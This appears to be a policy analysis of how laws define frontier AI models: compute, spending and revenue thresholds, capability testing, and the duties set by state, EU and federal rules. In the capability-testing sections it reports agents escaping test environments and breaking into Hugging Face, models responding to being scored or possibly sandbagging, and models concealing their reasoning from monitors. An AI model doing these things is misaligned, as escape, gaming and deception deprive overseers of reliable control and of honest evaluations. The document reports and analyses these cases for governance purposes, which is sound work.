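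But compute is easy to count only for people who have the developer's records. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. For many of them, the developer had published too little for a direct calculation. Using public remarks about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch concluded that its training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that runs from just above the EU line to the US line.

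Epoch estimated the training compute of some other models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU line, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Epoch also listed 22 models that it believed were below the line but could not confidently rule out. A government that wants to enforce a compute threshold therefore needs developers to report their figures, and probably needs some power to check them.

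### Why compute is a weakening proxy

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, then in two years it would take about 3 × 10²⁵ at the slower rate, which is below the US line. At the faster rate it would take less than 4 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU line.

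A developer can also start from a model that already has the ability. Besides distillation, Maldonado lists several ways to do this, including pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantisation, which stores its parameters less precisely. Producing the new model can take very little additional compute. New York's original text dealt with part of this problem by covering distilled models. The March amendments removed that coverage, which made the law simpler but easier to avoid.

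The third difficulty is the compute a model uses when it answers. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before responding. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so its training compute doesn't determine how well it performs. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which Ball and Ramakrishnan say could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Epoch thinks o1-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ operations to train. Within months, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in coding and mathematics.

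Customers can also run many small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of mini models working in parallel are less dangerous than one full-sized model just because each took less compute to train. Anyone who applies a compute threshold to one model at a time is effectively assuming that the small models are less dangerous.

A compute threshold can still be useful, even though a model below it may be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set now. Many of the small, efficient models also come from companies that train very large ones, so a rule that covered OpenAI as a company could have applied to o1-mini regardless of its training compute.

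Lawmakers must also decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention several hard cases:

- Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, which takes compute of its own.
- Some runs fail partway and restart from an earlier point.
- A future model might keep learning while customers use it, so that ordinary operation would also be training.
- A model above the line might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a model below the line.

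Two states could use the same number but answer these questions differently, so a model might count as a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

The FRONTIER Act's definition includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention generated data or failed runs. It is also somewhat unclear about a business that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. On one reading, the business would have to count the compute from the original run as well as its own, so a minor adjustment could make it a frontier developer. The final version of SB 1047 handled this better by giving fine-tuning its own threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

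A developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the most convenient method of counting, or to train slightly less. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model would drop to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations if its developer used 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The model would probably be a little less capable, but if the original was dangerous, this version would hardly be safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which could be expensive for both sides without making anyone safer.

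### How many models would each line cover?

A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations covered no models in 2023 but could cover hundreds by 2030. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch projected how many notable models would exceed the threshold if past trends continued, if development were much slower, and if it were much faster.

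| Epoch AI's scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

Raising the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would delay the appearance of models above it by only about a year. Epoch's median projection is that more than 100 models will exceed 10²⁷ by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

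Epoch's figures probably understate the total, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. Epoch includes only models it considers notable, such as those that are highly cited or state-of-the-art, and it counts several variants built on one training run as one model. When Epoch made the projection, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10²³, but it considered only 156 of them notable.

The projection is more than a year old, although Maldonado still relied on it in 2026. Its median scenario assumed that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6 times a year. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Developers can devote a larger share of their chips to one run, or train for longer, so the largest run can grow faster than chip supply for a while. But if chip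 supply continues to grow at its current rate, the median projection could prove too high.

Maldonado thinks the rising count means the line covers too many models, because developers would have to pay for audits and reports on models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Whether it covers too many depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to monitor the most advanced models, a fixed line will become too broad. If the purpose is to catch models that could help someone attack a hospital or make a weapon, the number of models above the line matters much less, although better defences might eventually justify raising the line. Efficiency gains also make a fixed line stricter in one respect and looser in another, because models just above and just below it become more capable each year.

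The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have worried mainly about covering too much. A new under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the under secretary to set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. If a much cheaper training method made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

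### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would largely avoid these problems by regulating companies. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could instead use spending on compute or a combination of tests.

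Their main practical argument is that companies change more slowly than models. A legislator with no technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than its use of reinforcement learning. The government has few AI specialists, and a high spending threshold would focus their work on a few companies.

They also point to dangers that don't come from any one model's characteristics. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's systems for monitoring its models. A company might combine a very capable AI agent that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot, creating a risk that neither posed alone. It could also use a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, without selling it. Rules about releasing models would address few, if any, of these problems.

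Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than the drug industry, because developers keep modifying their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them. The US government regulates medicines mainly one product at a time. This works because companies develop drugs slowly, and what a company does later rarely makes a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly managed, so many of the rules apply to the bank as a whole.

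This approach also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. If a law requires a report for every new model, someone has to decide whether a small change to an old one qualifies. A law about companies could instead require each developer to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and sooner if it is about to take a particularly risky step.

The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, combines the two approaches. It covers any company that has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the company's size determines how much more it has to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixture like this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds. The bill does not yet include a test for changed models, and gives officials 180 days to write one.

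One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. An attempt would also be easy to notice, because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act adds up the figures for a company and its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate, read literally, covers control "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct ownership. This is presumably a drafting mistake, since a directly owned subsidiary is the simplest way to divide a company's spending.

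The more serious objection to a spending threshold is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. This is already happening to some extent, since open-weight models are only 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis. Efficiency gains weaken a spending threshold as well as a compute threshold, because a company that needs less compute also needs less money.

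Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate in such a world and that they don't have a very good answer for the models behind the frontier. Lawmakers could write a second set of rules if only a manageable number of firms had the dangerous capability. Otherwise, governments might consider restricting who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They still want to regulate the largest developers, since new dangers will probably appear there first. That is a good argument for an entity-based regime, but lawmakers can't rely on one alone, because those dangers may later appear elsewhere.

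### Revenue, spending and the laboratory between them

California's test for a large developer uses an annual revenue threshold of $500 million. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the House discussion draft of June 2026 used the same figure. By July the sponsors had replaced it with two tiers that combine revenue with AI spending. A "large" developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a "very large" developer must have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

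Both figures are totals for the previous 36 months, so the revenue part of the test is much easier to meet than it first appears. A company could meet the lower threshold with average revenue of less than $17 million a year. AI spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Counting security and evaluation is slightly perverse, because a company just below a threshold could cross it by spending more on safety, though few companies will be that close.

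The invented companies below show how the tests differ. The first four have each trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the fifth builds its product on someone else's model. The AI company in the second row earned more than $500 million last year.

| Hypothetical company | Revenue, last 36 months | AI spending, last 36 months | "Large" in California? | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
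| Research laboratory | $40 million | $3 billion | No | Frontier developer only |
| Growing AI company | $4 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Large |
| Established AI company | $60 billion | $50 billion | Yes | Very large |
| Retail chain | $60 billion | $400 million | Yes | Frontier developer only |
| Small software firm | $6 million | $1 million | Not covered | Not covered |

These tests handle the software firm in the last row well. It hasn't trained a frontier model, so neither law treats it as a frontier developer, even if its product runs on one. The same would be true of a large bank that only used such a product.

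California's test counts the retail chain as large because it sells a lot of groceries, regardless of how much AI it develops. The FRONTIER Act's spending requirement handles this case more sensibly.

The research laboratory is more worrying. It has spent three times the federal minimum for a large developer, but it avoids the higher duties under both texts because it has hardly sold anything. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer, whatever its size, would still have to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. But a laboratory may have little revenue because it is keeping its best model for its own research, and a report due on deployment would not reveal much about that model.

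The result also depends on the period over which revenue is counted. If the laboratory had revenue of $40 million in each of the last two years, its total would be $80 million and it would count as large under the federal bill. It would still be far below California's threshold.

Revenue is a reasonable sign of whether a company can afford to comply, which is probably why lawmakers like it, but it works badly for companies that rely on investors' money. If complying cost this laboratory $10 million a year, that would be a quarter of its three-year revenue but only 1% of its average annual spending. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". A laboratory that has spent $3 billion would ordinarily seem to be one of those developers.

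The growing AI company has a similar advantage at the next tier. Its $12 billion of spending is high enough for it to count as very large, but its $4 billion of revenue is not, so it would avoid the independent assessments that the bill requires only at that tier.

Congress could fix both cases by basing the tiers on spending alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test does this, and would cover the laboratory whenever it had spent more than $1 billion the year before. The change would also cover some companies before they had a product, but a company that can raise a billion dollars for AI can afford to write down how it manages the risks.

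Trahan is reworking the bill, so there may be a chance to make this change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The changes they list cover state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help to build their successors, but not the size thresholds. If the July wording became law, officials could not close the gap themselves, because the only change they could make to the revenue test would be to raise it.

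## Can capability tests mark the boundary?

Capability tests are a better way than training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards, because they measure something much closer to what governments worry about. But they can't show that a model is harmless. The results depend on how hard the testers try, what tools they give the model and when they run the test, and an exercise that no model can complete one year may be easy the next. The most workable arrangement is probably to use compute and spending to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do.

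### From a harm to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards or duties begin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies that use such thresholds. To set a threshold, somebody has to choose a harm, an ability that would contribute to it, a set of tests, a passing level, who judges the results, and the safeguards that follow.

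A government that wants to prevent serious AI-enabled attacks has to decide how much harm an attack must cause to count. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, figures that also appear in some frontier AI laws. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a far higher threshold. A tester who used OpenAI's definition could reasonably ignore abilities that a state regulator would care about.

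The government then has to name the ability it is testing for. "Writing good code" is too broad, because every software company wants it. A reasonable choice would be the ability to take over a company-sized network that has ordinary defences, without an expert's help. This threshold would not cover models that only help skilled gangs work faster, so a government worried about those gangs would need another one.

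The tests should be as close as possible to the ability they are meant to measure. Exercises that each require one skill are easy to run and can show whether a model is worth testing further. A simulated network like AISI's can show whether the model can combine those skills. If novices are also a concern, the tests must include an uplift trial with people, because a model that can't finish an attack alone might still help someone past a step where they would have given up.

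Now suppose the testers give the model ten attempts at the network and judge it to have the dangerous ability if it succeeds at least five times. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would, by chance, score three or fewer in about 17% of such tests. A low success rate can also be dangerous. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt and five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders, but only if someone is watching. The government might therefore set the passing level at three successes in ten, which is what the first version of Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones.

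Someone also has to judge the test results. The developer knows the model best but loses money if it is classed as frontier. A government agency has less to lose but fewer specialists, and outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for access to the model. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security.

Finally, the government has to attach safeguards. In the hospital example, it might require the developer to block requests for exploits, offer the full version only to vetted defenders, monitor accounts and protect the parameters from theft. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* explains that test results can also inform safeguard design. If a model finds flaws easily but is poor at evading detection, as Irregular found with GPT-6 Astra, defenders have a reason to invest in monitoring.

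The safeguards need testing too. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

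The score for ability measures how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker could already get. A jailbreak might therefore score lower in 2028 than in 2026 without becoming less harmful, because other tools had improved. This makes sense for a company deciding which flaw to repair first, but it is awkward for a law. If a legal threshold were based on uplift, a model could drop below it just because other models had become more dangerous.

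### How the laboratories define their levels

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that legislation increasingly uses the companies' frameworks as a source, so the definitions in them matter beyond the companies. The table uses Anthropic's 2026 biological levels, and the other entries come from the three companies' 2025 policies.

| Company | Cyber levels | Biological levels |
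|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No formal level | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. **CB-2:** replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon |
| OpenAI | **High:** removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. **Critical:** helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
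| Google DeepMind | **Uplift level 1:** helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | **Uplift level 1:** helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, still starts by identifying the capability levels at which a model would need additional mitigations.

The companies' capability levels are fairly similar for biology but differ for cyber. OpenAI's Critical cyber level mostly concerns what a model can do alone, which a simulation can test directly. Google DeepMind's cyber level requires a judgement about how much harm the model would add, which depends on the attackers and the defences as well as the model. Added harm is closer to what the public cares about, but it is easier to dispute.

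Anthropic's 2025 policy set no formal capability threshold for cyber operations and committed the company only to keep monitoring them. The company still withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skill, so it evidently didn't need a threshold to act. But outsiders had no stated threshold to check the decision against.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision. Google DeepMind uses internal governance bodies, and none of the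 three arrangements gives an outsider a veto.

The consequences also differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards before the release of a High model and, for a Critical one, during development as well. Anthropic's policy requires safeguards once a model reaches CB-1, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. All three companies run trusted access programmes, which vet the people who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) fairly objects that the companies' thresholds mainly determine what developers must do rather than who may obtain the capability.

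### Why a low score proves little

A high score is usually good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw it out (under-elicitation). Sometimes testers stop too early. If AISI had ended GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy at 15 hours, just short of the median, it would have recorded at most six successes instead of 12. An attacker who waited a little longer would still have had a model that succeeded every time.

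Trained refusals can also hide what a model can do, but testing it without safeguards adds a risk. OpenAI says it had reduced its models' safeguards to fully test their cyber abilities when the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July.

The tools a model can use also change its test results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a compute threshold, and treats the boundary as moving with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. Testing one of the cheap models behind the ARTEX attacks without any tools would have given little indication of what the model and tools could do together. A threshold therefore has to specify the tools along with the model, and testers have to guess what customers will build later.

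A model might also recognise a test and act differently. The agents in the July breach, for instance, were evidently responding to being scored. Cheating inflates a model's score, but a model that deliberately did badly would be a worse problem for a safety threshold.

Developers have often looked for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some advanced internal models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't show that a model has hidden a dangerous ability from a test. OpenAI now measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. Testers can also train a copy of the model on similar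 tasks. If its score jumps, the original may have been holding back an ability.

### Tests that become too easy

Mythos Preview solved most of AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve about a year earlier. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it on the first attempt. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have roughly doubled during those five months.

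Biology tests have a similar problem. Mythos 5.1 already scored above 0.80 on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models.

A test that every new model passes can still show that a model is above a threshold, but not how far above. This limit matters most for laws with several levels. A government that wanted a separate level for models more dangerous than Astra would need a harder test than Zero Energy, and would have to start building it before such a model existed.

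### Testing a model that does not exist yet

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that developers generally can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it. A law based only on test results can therefore control release much more easily than development. Controlling release isn't enough, because the danger can begin earlier. The Hugging Face breach involved models still in testing, and someone could steal a model that its developer had never released.

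Developers can test a partly trained model, but the results may soon be out of date. Only the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved AISI's Cooling Tower network. A regulator who had used that network as the threshold and tested only the earlier checkpoint would have classified the model wrongly.

OpenAI assumes that a model in training may be dangerous. The company says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the isolated systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline for legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 30 November. The outline includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally. Anyone assessing a model before training would have to predict its abilities from its planned compute and the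 performance of earlier models, so even a regime based on capability would need to consider compute at that stage.

### Fair notice and secret tests

Under the legal principle of fair notice, a company should be able to find out whether a law applies to it before it faces a penalty. When the scope of a law is unclear, cautious companies spend money on duties they don't have, while others break the law by accident. President Biden's order had this problem, because two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model showed "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks.

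Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence is a more extreme case. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds the human brain's abilities in most functions or that could threaten humanity, and executives could go to prison for decades. Applying the ban would require deciding which functions count and how to compare them. A vague standard is tolerable in a law that only requires a report, but courts generally demand more clarity from a criminal law.

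A legislature can describe the ability in general terms and have an agency write the detailed tests. But US agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, take comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years. Congress can shorten the process, and agencies can sometimes skip it for good cause. If AISI's estimated trend continued, the length of task that models can handle would grow about 34-fold during a two-year process.

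Courts may also reject the agency's definition. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself which reading was better. A developer could similarly challenge an agency's definition of "frontier". Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly authorising the agency to define the term, though a very broad authorisation might exceed constitutional limits on how much power Congress can delegate.

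Publishing the tests would give developers the clearest notice, but they could then train their models to do well or badly on the test questions. A detailed test could also show attackers which methods the government fears most. The federal test of cyber capability under Order 14409 is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that outsiders don't know what standards the government is asking companies to meet. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CBS that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

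In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, Reed Albergotti points out that the United States has no secret methods of approving medicines or testing cars. But he thinks officials don't yet have much of a method to hide, and that a government would want to keep early knowledge of offensive cyber abilities private anyway.

The government could keep the test questions secret and publish nearly everything else, including the harm it is worried about, the ability it is testing, the approximate difficulty and how to appeal. Schools do this when they publish a syllabus but not the exam paper. Fair notice is less urgent while the federal scheme remains voluntary, but a mandatory scheme would need something like this.

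### Proposals for public criteria

Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to update it regularly. This could give companies one definition to follow instead of several. Maldonado also wants CAISI to consult the private sector, which is sensible because developers know the most about their models. But they also have the most to gain from a high threshold, so CAISI would need to publish its reasons. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also wants federal testing to be part of a safety regime, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

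Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) focuses on who assesses the models. Under Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. Liu recommends that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST, the federal standards agency, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access.

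These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, since the Department of Defense funds many of them and the National Security Agency is part of that department. They would probably be good at catching technical mistakes but might be less willing to say that an agency had set the threshold in the wrong place.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, proposes a common scale of hazard levels. It names no author and reads more like a politician's platform than a technical standard. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six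 months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to test whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

The idea for the scale came from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. With a scale like this, safeguards can rise gradually instead of all beginning at one line, and a clear structure can help people discuss how much risk is acceptable, as AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, says of risk tiers in general.

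But inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and a model, unlike a given amount of plutonium, can become more dangerous when someone writes better software for it. Officials would have to assign a level to each model together with its tools, and reconsider it as the tools improved. The document also leaves the hardest part to the agencies, since it doesn't specify what ability would put a model at any level. Six months is very little time to agree on that, given that AISI needed five months to build one test.

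### Compute decides who is tested, capability decides who is regulated

In a two-stage design, a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold must test it, and any further duties depend on the results. Anthropic proposed a similar design in June 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for dangerous biological, cyber and research abilities and for loss of control, and outside experts would review the results. The government could block or discourage deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

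This design makes much better use of compute than a rule that treats every large model as dangerous. A developer can calculate before training whether it will have to run the tests, which solves part of the fair notice problem. If the model is harmless, the developer has paid for an evaluation but doesn't have to restrict its customers. Anthropic's spending test would also cover a laboratory that California's revenue test misses because it invests heavily but sells little. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and can afford evaluations that a smaller rival might struggle to pay for.

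The cost of evaluation could grow as more models cross the compute line, but a cheap screening test would reduce it. METR's sample policy lets a developer rely on low-cost evaluations while its model is well behind the frontier and scores far below human experts on hazardous subjects. To illustrate the savings with invented figures, suppose screening costs $20,000 per model and a full evaluation costs $2 million. Epoch AI's median projection is that 235 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Fully evaluating all of them would cost $470 million. If screening showed that only 40 needed a full evaluation, the total would be about $85 million.

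The most serious weakness is that a dangerous model below the compute line, such as a distilled model or a small biological design tool, might never be tested. The government could set that line fairly low, since crossing it only leads to testing, and could have the power to call in a smaller model when there is evidence of danger, much as the European Commission can. Biological design tools would probably need their own test.

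The other danger is that officials treat a low score as proof of safety. A high score is usually much more reliable than a low one, so a model that scores above the threshold should face the extra duties at once, while one that scores below it should be exempt only until its next test. That test should come within months, or sooner if the developer gives the model substantially better tools.

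## What do the laws and bills require on each side of the boundary?

The frontier laws passed so far mostly require a few developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would add outside checks on whether a developer's plans are good enough. Ordinary businesses have no duties under these laws for using a frontier model. Their duties depend on what they use AI for, and some of those duties were weakened or postponed in 2026. The hardest case is a small company that modifies someone else's model, because American law isn't clear enough about which side of the boundary the company is on.

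### What covered developers already owe

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI and finds four duties in all of them. A developer has to maintain a safety framework (a document that explains which severe harms the developer is guarding against and how), publish at least a redacted version, assess what its models could do, and reduce the risks it finds. The regimes differ most on outside evaluation.

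| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the code |
| Assessment of model risks | Yes, with a public summary | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a report to the EU's AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Mandatory | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
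| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the Act | Yes | Yes |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Deadlines for reporting incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

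California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026.

The EU's maximum fine is much higher than California's or New York's. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million. A $1 million fine in California would be 0.005% of that revenue, so the company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about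 the fine.

California also leaves most of the substance to the developer. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, such as capability thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but it doesn't set the thresholds. The developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

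SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the breach probably didn't count as a loss of control under California law. It might have counted under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. Still, a law meant to give the state early warning should cover the theft of a model before anyone gets hurt.

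CSIS describes outside evaluation as the main unsettled point. New York legislators included it in an early version of the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later took it out. Illinois kept it, and a pending Michigan bill contains it too. CSIS sees an emerging consensus in the duties that remained, but it also notes that the laws that passed were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. The consensus is therefore much better evidence of what developers will accept than of what would prevent a catastrophe.

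### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as AI literacy and workforce development. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sorts frontier developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

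| Tier | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large | Publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Hire an independent auditor every year. Report on risks from internal use every three months. Register with the department |
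| Very large | Retain a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The incident rules are much stricter than California's. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters would count as an incident, as would any loss of control, even if it injured no one. A developer would also have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

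The bill separates auditing from verification. Auditors check whether a large developer kept the commitments in its framework, while verifiers assess whether those commitments were adequate. Verification matters more because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to a new under secretary of commerce. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the verifier would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get it toned down first. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that is enough. A redacted version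 of the report would become public within 30 days.

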